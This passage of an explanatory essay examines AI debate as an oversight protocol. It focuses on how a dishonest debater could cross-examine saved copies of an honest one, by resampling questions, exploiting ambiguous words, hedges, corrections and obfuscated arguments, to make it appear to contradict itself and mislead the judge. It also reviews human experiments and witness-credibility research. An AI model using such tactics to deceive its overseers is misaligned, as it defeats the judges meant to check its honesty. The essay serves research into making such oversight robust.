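Finally, **the honest debater must know how its opponent's copies will answer**. It has to find one error among as many as 2ⁿ steps, which is too many to ask about them all. Barnes and colleagues assumed that each debater, as a copy of the other, would know everything the other knew. If the opponent's copies would answer a question consistently, the honest debater would know their answer, and if not, it would know how likely each answer was.

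The theorem from Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't need this assumption, because the opponent's work is already written out. The assumption is also separate from the problem of obfuscated arguments, where neither debater knows where the flaw is. Prover-estimator debate handles some of those arguments, but it gives up direct counterarguments. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, lists as an open problem whether an improved version could restore counterarguments, and perhaps cross-examination, without losing that benefit.

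A reader of the 2020 write-up doubted that each copy would know everything the other knew. Suppose two copies of a person race to solve separate puzzles. Each would sensibly concentrate on its own puzzle, so neither would know what the other had worked out, even if it could have looked. In a debate, the honest side might likewise put all its effort into its own case and never find the flaws in its opponent's.

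The reply was that the debaters could share activations as well as weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, while activations are the intermediate results it computes as it reads a particular text. Both debaters' answers would then come from the same internal computation, with the model "consulted twice", once for each side. The reply expressed a fair amount of uncertainty about this, and more about whether anything in this general direction would work. Sharing activations wouldn't help if the debaters were different models, or if each reasoned privately for a long time before answering.

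## How can a dishonest debater make an honest one appear to contradict itself?

Barnes and colleagues assumed that the honest debater could predict its opponent's answers, because both debaters are copies of the same model. The dishonest debater should be able to predict the honest one's answers equally well. It can look for a question that copies of the honest debater will answer differently, ask it ten times, and show the judge the answer that fits worst with what the honest debater has written.

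Copies of an honest debater might disagree because a word has two correct meanings, because the debater isn't sure, because it has corrected a mistake, or because it can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument. The exchanges illustrating these causes are invented. They follow from the published rules, but Barnes and colleagues reported no debate in which an honest debater lost this way.

The team looked for people who could beat its honest debaters. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* asked for volunteers who were "very good at argumentation and deception" and believed that a dishonest strategy should win. If they failed, the team planned to recruit more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins. Barnes and Christiano's list of the problems they had found by that December includes evasion, debates that loop forever and obfuscated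 arguments, but not an honest debater who seemed to contradict itself.

This is only weak evidence that the attack would fail. Nobody can copy a human debater, so a volunteer could at most question a teammate instead of a copy, and couldn't collect ten independent answers and show the judge the worst one.

### One word with two correct meanings

In the iceberg debate, the honest debater argues that the water level stays the same when the air escapes, because a floating object displaces its own weight of water and the iceberg's weight doesn't change.

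The dishonest debater asks several copies of the honest debater whether the iceberg's weight changes when the air escapes. One copy says yes, because the air had mass, so the iceberg's mass times gravity is now smaller. Another says no, because the iceberg would press down on scales as hard as before. The dishonest debater shows the judge both answers and says that its opponent can't decide whether the weight changes, even though the opponent's whole argument depends on it.

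Both copies are right. If the iceberg holds 20 litres of trapped air, losing that air reduces its mass by about 26 grams. But the surrounding air pushes up slightly on any object, and more on a larger one. The sealed bubble makes the iceberg 20 litres larger, which gives it about 26 grams of extra lift on the scales. Losing the bubble removes both the mass and the lift, so the scales show no change. For the same reason, a plastic bag loosely filled with air weighs the same on kitchen scales as an empty one.

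The whole iceberg weighs about 90 kilograms, so 26 grams makes no visible difference to the water level, whichever meaning the debater uses. The dishonest argument about displacement, by contrast, needs one meaning in one step and another in the next. A judge could tell the two cases apart by trying each meaning and checking whether the conclusion still follows. But the judge would have to follow the physics to do this, and debate is meant for judges who can't.

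Honest debaters run into ambiguity in practice. Barnes and Christiano found that their physics problems sometimes left debaters unsure which answer was correct or what they could assume. They let debaters consult a "question-definer", a person who knew about as much physics as the judge and saw questions about the problem's wording but not the debate. The definer's answers settled what the original problem meant, but not what a debater meant by "weight" halfway through an argument.

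Some claims have no good yes-or-no answer. Barnes and Christiano gave the example "The King of France is bald". One honest copy might call this false because France has no king, while another might decline to call it true or false. The team changed its rules so that debaters argued about which answer to a question was better, instead of whether a claim was true. A debater could still ask a copy a yes-or-no question.

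### A hedge and a demand for yes or no

Suppose the honest debater writes that the iceberg has a 70% chance of tipping over as the air escapes. Its opponent asks ten copies of the honest debater, "Will it tip over? Answer yes or no."

If every copy gives the answer it thinks more likely, all ten say yes. The dishonest debater can then tell the judge that its opponent was certain in private and is now hedging. If the copies instead say yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, the dishonest debater has a 97% chance of getting at least one "no" from ten questions, which it can show the judge next to a "yes".

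A copy could ignore the instruction and reply that the chance is 70%, which fits into 200 characters. This is the best answer, but it looks like a refusal to commit. Barnes and colleagues hoped that an honest debater would quote evasive answers to the judge as a sign of bad faith, but a dishonest debater can quote a careful answer for the same purpose.

Scoring, like cross-examination, can discourage hedging. Barnes and Christiano considered a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. An honest debater says 98%, while a dishonest one says 99.99%. In the 98% of cases where the claim is true, the dishonest debater looks more accurate. If training rewards only wins, debaters learn to overstate their confidence. The team therefore changed the scoring to reward accurate probabilities, but a copy that has to answer yes or no can't state a probability.

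Even copies that agree perfectly can produce an apparent contradiction. When Barnes and Christiano drew out two honest physics arguments, each had around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written down. Suppose an honest debater is 97% sure of each of 30 claims, and that a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. If the opponent asks about each claim separately, the reasonable answer is yes every time. If it asks whether all 30 are right, the reasonable answer is no, because the chance is only about 40% (0.97³⁰). The dishonest debater can then tell the judge that its opponent stands by every step of an argument that it believes contains a mistake. This sounds absurd, even though it accurately describes the honest debater's view and that view is sensible.

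### A correction

In the first round, the honest debater writes that the iceberg floats exactly as it did before, so the water level stays the same. The opponent objects that the iceberg would sit lower. The honest debater thinks this through and concedes the objection, because the iceberg in this invented example has about 28 litres of ice above the water at first, but only about 8 litres once the air has gone. The total displacement is still 90 litres, so its conclusion about the water level is still right.

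The dishonest debater then questions a copy saved just after the original sentence. It asks whether the iceberg sits lower once the air has escaped, and the copy says it floats just as before. In the main thread, the honest debater now says that the iceberg sits lower.

Almost every copy of the honest debater from that moment will defend the original sentence, so the dishonest debater doesn't need luck or repeated questions to expose a contradiction. A copy might notice the mistake while answering, but then its answer conflicts with the sentence it has just written. Barnes and colleagues designed cross-examination so that a liar would lose whether its copies agreed or disagreed, and an honest debater that has made a mistake is in a similar position.

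The honest debater's one advantage over a liar is that the objection it ceded is in the transcript, so a judge who reads the earlier rounds can see that it openly changed its mind. A debater that spots its own mistake before anyone objects has no ceded objection to point to.

The kind of question the opponent asks also matters. In the worked example from Barnes and colleagues, the question was whether "the iceberg's displacement" included the air. A debater knows what it meant by a phrase when it wrote it, so its answer to that question shouldn't change as it learns more. But whether the iceberg sits lower is a question about the world, and a debater should change its answer if it learns that the answer was wrong. The 2020 rules allow both kinds of question and contain no instruction for the judge to treat them differently.

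The version for human teams penalises a correction more directly. Suppose Ben makes the same mistake about the iceberg and later realises that it sits lower. Ann questions him about his original sentence, he gives the corrected answer, and she challenges it. Ben's teammate comes back into the room, reads only as far as the original sentence, and answers that the iceberg floats as Ben first described. Ann's teammate, who has read the whole debate, has to guess which answer came from Ben's teammate. This is easy because only Ben's answer reflects what the debaters said after that sentence. Ann's team wins the whole debate, although Ben's answer was correct.

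The rule as written permits Ann's challenge, because Ben's answer depends on something that happened after his original statement. The test can show that he changed his answer, but not whether he did so because he had learned something or because the old answer had become inconvenient. Detailed notes wouldn't help him, since his teammate can't see any that he wrote after the mistake. Ben could protect himself by repeating his original statement, even though he now knows it is wrong.

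### A flaw that nobody can find

The dishonest debater can also create uncertainty. Barnes and colleagues described a counting problem in which both debaters know a total but can only estimate its parts. Suppose both remember there are 168 primes up to 1,000, but neither knows how many are in each half of the range. The dishonest debater claims there are 169, with 96 up to 500 and 73 above 500. The honest debater knows the total is one too high but thinks either count could be the wrong one.

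The dishonest debater asks ten copies of the honest one which of the two counts is wrong. If each copy guesses at random, there is a 99.8% chance that both answers will appear. The dishonest debater can then tell the judge that its opponent insists there is a mistake but can't decide where it is.

The dishonest debater can do even more damage by asking about the counts separately. About half the copies will guess yes when asked whether there are 96 primes up to 500, and about half will guess yes when asked whether there are 73 above 500. With ten questions about each count, the dishonest debater has a 99.8% chance of getting at least one yes for each. Since 96 and 73 add up to 169, the honest debater then seems to have conceded the debate.

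Barnes and Christiano had noticed part of this problem. If two claims can't both be true, a debater that gives each a 50% chance hasn't expressed what it believes. They proposed that debaters take their opponent's earlier questions and answers into account. The honest debater would then say that the first count has a 50% chance of being right, and that if it is right, the second has no chance. Separate copies can't do this, because they are kept from knowing each other's answers so that liars can't coordinate their stories.

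The honest debater's best reply is that one of the counts must be wrong, but it doesn't know which. The dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument. Barnes and Christiano found that the two situations look very similar to a judge. In both, one side presents a long argument and the other says that there is probably a flaw but can't find it.

A model could avoid the problem in this example just by remembering a few facts about primes, but dishonest debaters can build such arguments deliberately. In Barnes and Christiano's method, the dishonest debater picks a claim that sounds relevant and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the debater's answer is wrong. It argues that the claim is true and that the claim supports the answer, then defends both steps in the same way. In their formal version, the argument grows from two steps to four and then eight. Exactly one step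 is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. With four steps, two copies of the honest debater that guess which step is false will disagree 75% of the time.

### Ten questions, one quotation

Only the honest debater's correction reliably gives the dishonest debater conflicting statements on the first try. The other methods often depend on asking the same question repeatedly and showing the judge the most damaging answer.

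If each copy's answer has a probability *q* of conflicting with the main thread, the chance of at least one conflict in ten answers is 1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰.

| Chance that one copy conflicts (*q*) | At least one conflict in ten answers | At least one conflict in fifty answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% |
| 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |

The last column applies if the dishonest debater can ask ten copies about each of five claims. In that case, an honest debater that is 99% reliable on every question would still give its opponent something to quote in about two debates out of five.

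These figures assume that *q* is the same for every question, but it will vary. An honest debater might answer most questions perfectly and a few badly. If 5% of questions confused every copy and the rest confused none, asking a randomly chosen question ten times would produce a conflict only 5% of the time, not 40%. But if the dishonest debater knows its opponent as well as the theory assumes, it will choose the confusing questions.

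Repeated questioning also makes a contradiction weaker evidence of dishonesty. Suppose an honest copy gives a conflicting answer 10% of the time and a dishonest copy 50% of the time. If the questioner asks once, a dishonest debater is five times as likely as an honest one to be contradicted. If it asks ten times, it will find at least one conflict for 65% of honest debaters and 99.9% of dishonest ones, so a dishonest debater is only about one and a half times as likely to be contradicted.

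Ten answers without a conflict would be much stronger evidence of honesty than a conflict is of dishonesty. An honest debater would manage this about 35% of the time, and a dishonest one about 0.1% of the time, unless it had settled on a consistent story beforehand. But the questioner has no reason to show the judge ten answers that agree, so the judge sees only the weaker evidence.

### How much a contradiction should count

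Suppose a questioner can make 95% of dishonest debaters and 40% of honest ones appear to contradict themselves. These figures are invented, although ten questions would give the 40% if each honest copy had a 5% chance of conflicting. Out of 100 debaters of each kind, 95 dishonest ones and 40 honest ones would appear to contradict themselves, so about 70% of the debaters who appear to do so would be dishonest.

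After seeing the conflict, a judge who began with no opinion should therefore be about 70% confident that the debater is dishonest. A judge who had good reasons to think the debater was 80% likely to be honest should still be about 63% confident that it is honest.

Barnes and colleagues told judges that a debater should lose if there is compelling evidence that it has lied or misled. If judges with no other evidence treat every conflict as compelling, they will be wrong about 30% of the time. A careful judge could decide that one conflict isn't compelling, but would need some idea of how often honest debaters produce conflicts, which the transcript doesn't provide.

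There is some evidence that contradictions are a sign of dishonesty. An article from Harvard describes research in which language models' deceptive answers were much more likely than honest ones to flip when the researchers reworded the question. When they sampled a new response, deceptive recommendations often became honest, while honest ones usually stayed the same. This supports the idea behind cross-examination, because a dishonest debater should then have a higher *q* than an honest one.

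However, a debater trained under cross-examination has a strong reason to keep its lies consistent. If training reduced the share of dishonest debaters that could be caught giving conflicting answers from 95% to 40%, a conflict would no longer help the judge identify them. If the share fell to 20%, a conflict would be evidence of honesty, and a judge who punished it would favour liars.

### What readers of the 2020 write-up noticed

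A commenter asked whether an honest debater could have "similar problems", either naturally or because someone set them up, but thought context would probably prevent them. An honest argument might use *x* to mean 2 at one point and 4 at another because the debater squared it in between, but anyone who saw the surrounding argument would know which value it meant.

This is a reasonable answer if the judge reads both passages in full and can follow them. In a recursive debate, the judge concentrates on the last round and uses earlier ones only as background. A quoted answer has at most 200 characters, and the dishonest debater chooses which one to quote. The judge could look up the earlier passage, but would still need to understand why squaring *x* made both answers correct. Context also doesn't much help a debater that really has changed its mind, or one whose copies are guessing.

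The same commenters came closer to the problem when they discussed the game for teams of two. One, who had proposed the yes-or-no rule for teammates, saw that it could make an honest team lose over an obscure question. Two honest physicists who agreed about the iceberg could easily disagree about a more sophisticated version of whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

Another reader defended having a person compare the answers. If one teammate says "dog" and the other says "canine", a person can see that the difference doesn't matter in most debates, but a strict rule would count the answers as different. This is a good argument for leaving the decision to a judge, as the main 2020 rules do. However, judges can tell whether a difference matters only when they understand the words, and few people know that "weight" can have two meanings for an iceberg.

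The reader also worried that yes-or-no questions would catch fewer liars. In a word-guessing game, the player who chose the word can cheat by switching to another that fits all the answers so far. Asking the absent teammate to name the word would expose this, but a yes-or-no question might not. Narrow questions make honest debaters easier to trap and let some dishonest ones go undetected.

In the game for teams, a losing debater has reason to challenge even without grounds for suspicion, because a blind guess wins half the time. Penalizing a wrong guess with a loss wouldn't change this. If each team had only one challenge, and using it also used up the other team's, a dishonest team might challenge early just to stop the honest team from challenging. The commenter who proposed the yes-or-no rule called the reward for blind guessing a fatal flaw and wrote that a baseless challenge should almost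 never succeed.

The version with copies doesn't meet this standard either. Suppose a dishonest debater expects to win 20% of the time on its arguments alone. If it has a 65% chance of finding a conflict, and the judge treats half of all conflicts as proof of lying, it would win about 33% of the time through this attack alone. Ten unhelpful answers would hurt its chances very little, because it wouldn't have to show them to the judge.

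### How the honest debater can respond

The honest debater's most direct defence is to explain why its answers don't conflict. For the iceberg's weight, it could write: "Both are true. The iceberg loses 26 g of air, but on a scale the surrounding air was already holding those 26 g up." This takes 115 characters, nearly half of the 250 the debater has for its argument in a round. The accusation, "They said the weight falls. Now they say it doesn't", takes about 50.

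An explanation after the fact also sounds like an excuse. The dishonest debater in the original iceberg debate would explain that it had meant the ice alone, and a judge who has learned to distrust such explanations may distrust an honest one too. The honest debater does better if it offers to accept either meaning. It can tell the judge to assume that the weight falls by 26 grams, or that it doesn't fall at all, and show that the water stays in the tub either way. The dishonest debater can't do the same with displacement, because its argument fails under both meanings.

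This defence doesn't work for a correction, where one of the answers was wrong. The honest debater then has to admit the mistake and show that its conclusion doesn't depend on the wrong answer. If the conclusion does depend on it, the debater may deserve to lose because its argument was bad, not because it lied.

The honest debater could also argue that the conflict is irrelevant. Two copies might disagree about whether the iceberg tips over, but that makes no difference to the water level. Liars use this defence too, and one commenter expected that a debater caught on a point would immediately argue that the point didn't matter. The judge's instructions also weaken the defence, because if one debater never lies, even a minor lie shows which debater is dishonest. The honest debater therefore has to convince the judge that the conflict wasn't a lie.

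An honest debater might be able to make the accusation itself the subject of the debate. Barnes suggested to Filan that debaters could argue about whether a claim used "a dubious persuasive strategy", and that separate monitors could watch for anything suspicious. The honest debater could then object that its opponent had asked ten copies and quoted only one. This would be hard to prove, since the 2020 rules describe questioning the *other* debater's copies, but not collecting nine favourable answers from one's own. Making the contradiction the next topic is also risky because whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so a side issue about tipping icebergs could decide the whole question.

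Finally, the honest debater can question its opponent in return, starting with the question that caused the trouble. According to a reply in the comments, the team defined a question's meaning by asking a copy of the person who wrote it, saved at the time of writing. The honest debater could therefore ask such copies of its opponent what "weight" had meant. If they all give the same definition, the honest debater can show that its answer was correct under that definition. If they give several, the judge can see that the question was ambiguous.

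It can also look for contradictions in the dishonest debater's own argument. Using the invented rates of 95% and 40%, and assuming that each side's result is independent of the other's, there are four possible outcomes when both debaters cross-examine:

| Who appears to contradict themselves | Share of debates |
|---|---|
| Only the dishonest debater | 57% |
| Both debaters | 38% |
| Neither debater | 3% |
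| Only the honest debater | 2% |

This is much better for the honest debater than being questioned without asking anything back. When only one debater has a conflict, it is the dishonest one about 97% of the time. A judge who waits for the results from both sides will rarely punish the wrong debater on this evidence alone.

When both debaters appear to contradict themselves, the judge has similar evidence against each. The judge knows that at least one is supposed to be perfectly honest, but can't use the contradictions to tell which. Barnes and colleagues worried that a dishonest debater might try to confuse the debate or force a draw, and that cross-examination could give it new ways to do so. A debater that expects to lose on its arguments would benefit if the judge chose at random.

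## Do truthful people contradict themselves under questioning, and are they blamed for it?

Truthful people contradict themselves under questioning, and those who judge them often take it as a sign of lying. Most of the evidence comes from refugees and witnesses, not debates. OpenAI's write-ups don't report how often honest debaters won with cross-examination or describe any who lost because of it. Researchers at New York University later found a few debates in which the honest debater said something false, the opponent exposed it, and the judge chose the wrong answer.

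### OpenAI's physics debates

The OpenAI team's first plan for measuring debate would have produced useful figures. Debaters would write free-text statements of up to 350 characters. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, would then read the transcripts and pick an answer. The team would compare their accuracy with judges' accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might argue for either answer.

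Barnes and colleagues gave up this plan during 2019. They worried that online workers would rush, and more careful judges had also struggled with free-text debates. They replaced the statistical comparison with the target of over 90% correct within ten minutes, partly because the target was faster to check. They also wanted everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage.

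From then on, they mostly tested the rules among themselves, because they thought the rules still had too many obvious faults to be worth testing on outsiders. They ran debates, looked for ways the dishonest side could win, changed the rules to prevent them, and ran more debates.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that need little mathematics but a careful grasp of concepts. The team had also tried questions about a text from which the judge saw only short quotations. It preferred physics because ambiguous words cause the most problems when the judge has to deal with unfamiliar ideas.

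Cross-examination came out of this process. Barnes and colleagues wrote that it "seems to help in practice", but didn't report how many debates used it or how often the honest debater won with and without it.

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for having people pretend to be the models and seeing what happened. She also said the exact rules were almost irrelevant. The team was changing them to learn which problems a new rule could fix and which were more fundamental. A few debates that no longer fail in the old way may be enough for that purpose, but they can't show how often a new rule harms the honest side.

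In August 2020, Barnes sought volunteers for a test in which trained honest debaters would face dishonest ones, and judges from Mechanical Turk would spend five minutes on the final round. OpenAI offered the honest debaters $30 an hour, ideally for at least five hours a week over two months or more. Barnes expected the honest side to win if it understood why its answer was good and had practised its strategy a bit. Without that practice, someone who knew the right answer could presumably still defend it badly. The December update from Barnes and Christiano gives no win rates.

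Barnes and Christiano got poor judgements from workers on another recruitment site, Positly, partly because the workers weren't paying attention. The team therefore accepted as judges only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Such judges should be good at noticing that two answers differ, but they may be worse at seeing that both are correct, because that can depend on the physics.

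### The closest cases in the OpenAI debates

Two of the team's examples show honest debaters in positions where cross-examination could have hurt them, although nobody quoted a copy's answers in either.

One example is an outline of an honest argument about three icebergs. A note beside it admits that the honest debater would probably lose if the judge examined one claim, because the writer hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. The debater "would need to backtrack and restructure" that part to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including gravity and the buoyancy from water and air. The answer was right, but the published argument didn't support it well enough. Copies of the debater saved before the restructuring would keep defending the weaker version.

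In the same outlines, a little doubt could be enough for the honest debater to lose. The two sides gave similar probabilities for the claims at the ends of the honest arguments, and the largest gap was roughly 100% against 96%. Barnes and Christiano noted that a judge would often have to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable. One awkward quotation could easily reduce a judge's confidence from 99% to 95%.

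In the other example, Barnes played both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that, without friction, the water from both must go equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. She argued dishonestly that water from one pipe would go further, using Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure. When arguing the honest side, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the flaw.

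The honest debater might have looked inconsistent under cross-examination even while telling the truth. Its copies could have guessed at different flaws in the argument, or accepted every step and still rejected the conclusion.

### A measured comparison with a single adviser

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) provides the figures that the OpenAI write-ups lack, though for a different kind of debate. The 19 participants at New York University included 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team. The debaters read a science-fiction story, on average about 27,700 characters long, then argued for opposite answers to a question about it. The judge saw only their arguments and the short passages they quoted from the story.

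Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust them. The judge could ask questions after each round and decided when to stop.

For comparison, some judges talked to a single adviser instead. This adviser argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and the judge didn't know which. The researchers also tried both formats with GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, in place of the human experts.

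| Format | Number of sessions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Debate between people | 154 | 84% |
| Single human adviser | 96 | 74% |
| Debate between GPT-4 debaters | 87 | 78% |
| Single GPT-4 adviser | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point advantage of human debate over a human adviser is statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.04). The judges' 84% accuracy is below OpenAI's target of over 90%. However, some of the questions were ambiguous or had a wrong answer marked as correct, and Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would have scored about 92.5%. The better half of the judges were right in at least 90% of the human debates.

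The judges stated a probability for each answer instead of just naming a winner. Their score was log₂ *p*, where *p* was the probability they assigned to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round they requested. This is a proper scoring rule, so judges get the best average score by stating what they believe. A judge who is 70% sure scores −0.88 on average by saying 70%, but −1.35 by saying 95% (before the deduction for extra rounds).

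Judges of human debates averaged −0.89. Judges with a human adviser averaged −1.24, worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

Stating a probability lets a judge treat a contradiction as weak evidence. A judge who is 80% sure of the honest debater's answer can drop to 65% after an awkward exchange and still favor that answer. The judges were sometimes overconfident, though. When they were at least 95% confident in a human debate, they were right only 88% of the time.

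The experiment had no saved copies. The judge directly questioned debaters who knew everything both sides had written so far, so the 84% is not evidence about whether cross-examination works. But the experiment does show how judges treat an honest debater whose statements don't hold up.

### Judges who catch an honest debater in a falsehood

Under the 2018 proposal for debate, judges would vote automatically against any debater they caught lying. OpenAI's later instructions were similar. Michael and colleagues dropped the rule because the argument for it assumes that both sides play perfectly, but their honest debaters sometimes misread the story. A judge also can't always tell whether a debater has lied. The researchers wanted to see how judges would treat lies without being told how to, so they asked judges only how likely each answer was to be the one the question's writer had marked correct.

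The judges usually decided strongly against a debater they had caught in an obvious lie, and this sometimes led them to the wrong answer. In one debate, about the story "Jupiter's Joke", the honest debater had misread part of the story. In at least one other, the honest debater lied deliberately, thinking it would help. A dishonest debater could also win by convincing the judge that the honest one had lied.

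This last case is the closest in these experiments to the attack that cross-examination makes possible. The dishonest debater only had to make the honest one look like a liar, not prove its own answer. It managed to discredit the honest debater without copies to question or ten answers to choose from.

False statements by honest debaters seem to have been a minor cause of wrong verdicts. The judges were wrong in about 25 human debates, and the researchers labelled each mistake with one or more causes. In 8% of them, or about two debates, the honest debater had said something false and been exposed. Slight differences in meaning contributed to another 8%. The most common problem, in 46%, was that the honest debater failed to use important evidence.

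These percentages cover only the debates that judges got wrong. They leave out honest debaters who said something false but won anyway, so they don't show how often being exposed led a debater to lose. The label for exposed falsehoods may also miss debates where the honest debater told the truth but the judge thought it had lied.

A debater also needs time to explain an apparent contradiction. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer, so the debaters could not respond to the judge's final reasoning. Michael and colleagues suggested making judges wait at least one more round in both situations. An accusation of lying might make a judge switch, and the extra round would give the honest debater a chance to answer it.

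Michael and colleagues expected a norm against exposed lies to become more useful as debaters improve. Stronger honest debaters should misread less often, but stronger dishonest debaters should also get better at making true statements look false. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

In the sessions with a single GPT-4 adviser, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% when it argued for the right one. The researchers suggested that a badly told lie gives a judge something definite to catch. A judge may never stop doubting an honest adviser, because there is no lie to catch. Human advisers were better liars, and misled the judge in 40% of the sessions in which they argued for the wrong answer.

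### Refugees whose accounts change

Michael and colleagues compared debate with trials in which lawyers argue for opposing sides. Critics of such trials complain that lawyers can distort the facts, partly by how they handle witnesses. Psychologists have studied truthful people's changing accounts much more closely than debate researchers have, especially in asylum cases, where an applicant's own story may be the main evidence.

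Officials who decide asylum cases rely heavily on consistency. *Untested assumptions*, a review of psychological research on credibility, describes a 2005 study of members of the Swedish Migration Board by Granhag and colleagues. Their most common rule of thumb was to look for contradictions between the accounts an applicant gave on different occasions. The rule works well only if people who have lived through persecution can tell the same clear story each time.

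Herlihy, Scragg and Turner tested the assumption that truthful accounts stay consistent, using refugees who had arrived through an official programme. These refugees hadn't needed to apply for asylum, so they had no reason to invent anything. Their accounts still changed between interviews, more in peripheral details than in central ones. People with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and a longer gap between their interviews had more discrepancies. According to *Untested assumptions*, this suggests that officials who look for contradictions may be most likely to disbelieve the most traumatised applicants.

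The study is good evidence that truthful people contradict themselves. It can't show how many would have lost an asylum case as a result, since these refugees never had to make one, and it doesn't show whether liars contradict themselves more. *Refugee blues*, a discussion of asylum in the UK and Europe, argues that judges are wrong to assume that discrepancies *necessarily* indicate fabrication. That claim is suitably limited, since a discrepancy could still be some evidence of lying.

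Discrepancies between a person's accounts can be large. *Associations between memory loss and trauma in US asylum seekers* describes a 75-year-old woman from the Democratic Republic of Congo who spoke to a clinician as if her experiences had all happened within a few months. Her written statement had placed them in separate episodes over several years. An official comparing the two accounts could easily have concluded that she had made one of them up, but the clinicians attributed such problems to difficulty remembering dates. Nobody could check her history independently, so her case is weaker evidence than the study of refugees with no motive to lie.

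The same clinicians also saw questioning help people remember. A 58-year-old woman from Malaysia said her interview was bringing back some of the details. Repeating questions and guiding people back to the subject sometimes produced a more complete account. A fuller second account will differ from the first, so an official who treats every difference as suspicious will count the added detail against the person.

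Truthful accounts can also be vague. *Untested assumptions* describes research by Graham, Herlihy and Brewin on the belief that truthful accounts are detailed. They found that asylum seekers with PTSD and depression were more prone to "overgeneral" memory, in which a person recalls the general character of events rather than specific occasions. Such an applicant may give an official little detail without hiding anything.

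### Consistency and accuracy

Witnesses to crimes face similar suspicion. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?*, a study of repeated eyewitness interviews, notes that judges and other legal professionals are very suspicious of changes in testimony, which they attribute to bad memory or dishonesty. Earlier research had found that consistency and accuracy aren't strongly related.

This is less surprising if one counts details instead of judging whole witnesses. Suppose a witness gives 40 details in each of two interviews and changes two of them. If the old and new versions can't both be true, the witness was wrong about each of those two details at least once, but may be right about the other 38. Another witness might give the same 40 details both times and be wrong about ten of them. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* therefore compares the interviews detail by detail.

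Social pressure may also keep a witness consistent. The researchers suggested that using the same interviewer each time should reduce the pressure to repeat the first account and make witnesses expect to add something new. People who know that a change will count against them have a reason to keep an answer they now doubt, and a rule that punishes debaters for contradicting themselves gives debaters the same reason.

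### Leading questions and corrections

The wording of a question can also make a truthful person give a wrong answer. *Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* studied children who learned, before an interview about something they had experienced, that they could say they were unsure or correct the interviewer. Their answers were 85% accurate when the questions were appropriate, but only 59% accurate when the questions were suggestive, pushing the child towards a particular answer. Lawyers often ask suggestive questions in cross-examination.

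Children who corrected the interviewer coped better with suggestive questions. Those who avoided answering did worse, even after accounting for their level of development. In the ordinary part of the interview, however, children who made fewer corrections were more accurate, so correcting the interviewer isn't always a sign of reliability. The researchers also pointed to earlier evidence that practice and feedback on handling suggestive questions can reduce inconsistency.

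An experiment in *Lie for Me* shows why a changed answer may be the better one. Children watched a chemist perform a magic show, and an interviewer then bluntly asked them to say that she had broken a test tube. None had said so when describing the show in their own words, but 34 of the 54 (63%) did when asked. Five claimed to have seen it happen.

A week later, the children learned that the first interviewer had made mistakes and led children to make them too. About a third of those who had accused the chemist repeated the accusation, and most of the others took it back. A judge who took consistency as a sign of accuracy would have believed the children who were still wrong over those who had corrected themselves.

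The interviewer in this experiment asked outright for a false statement, which goes well beyond normal cross-examination, so the 63% isn't an estimate of how often children give way to a lawyer. But the children's second answers were more accurate because they had learned something in between, and an honest debater's might be more accurate for the same reason.

### What carries over to saved copies

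Discrepancies in refugees' accounts were associated with PTSD symptoms and the time between interviews. Neither factor affects a saved copy of a debater, which has no trauma, doesn't forget or tire, and starts from the same transcript whether its opponent questions it one round later or five. Because bad memory can't explain a contradiction between two copies, such a contradiction may be stronger evidence of dishonesty than one between two interviews with a refugee.

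Leading questions carry over more directly to AI debate. A dishonest debater could ask a copy, "Since the iceberg gets lighter when the air escapes, it floats higher, doesn't it?" The iceberg does get very slightly lighter, so an agreeable copy might say yes. A better answer would correct the question: "No. It loses about 26 g, but it sits lower because the trapped air was helping to hold it up." This fits easily into 200 characters. The research on children suggests that correcting the question would protect the debater better than refusing to answer, but how often language models go along with leading questions needs separate evidence.

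An honest debater also lacks some of the protection a witness has. A witness who changes their account can say, in the same interview, that they have since remembered something or were guessing before. A copy of the debater saved before it learned better can't do this, so only the debater in the main thread can explain the change.

The asylum official can also compare two whole accounts and see how much stayed the same, but a debate judge may see only the answer the opponent chose to quote. If copies of an honest debater agree on everything important and differ on one peripheral detail, the opponent can show the judge only that detail.

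The findings about judges probably apply best to AI debate, at least while the judges are people. Swedish officials looked for contradictions as a rule of thumb, and the judges in New York punished lies without being told to. Telling judges to overlook harmless contradictions might help, but only if they follow the instruction. Barnes told Filan that the OpenAI team had basically assumed judges would follow their instructions, and she worried that a debater might persuade them not to.

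## Do language models give stable honest answers, and do model judges punish hedging?

Language models often change their answers even when they have no motive to deceive, and some model judges mark down correct answers that sound unsure. How often either happens depends heavily on the model, the question and the wording. Almost all the measurements come from ordinary question answering, so they are only a rough guide to how copies of an honest debater would behave.

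A model may change its answer by chance, because it gave in to an objection, or because it found a real mistake. Many benchmarks count all three as the same "flip", and a judge who sees only two conflicting quotations might do the same.

### Rewording and resampling

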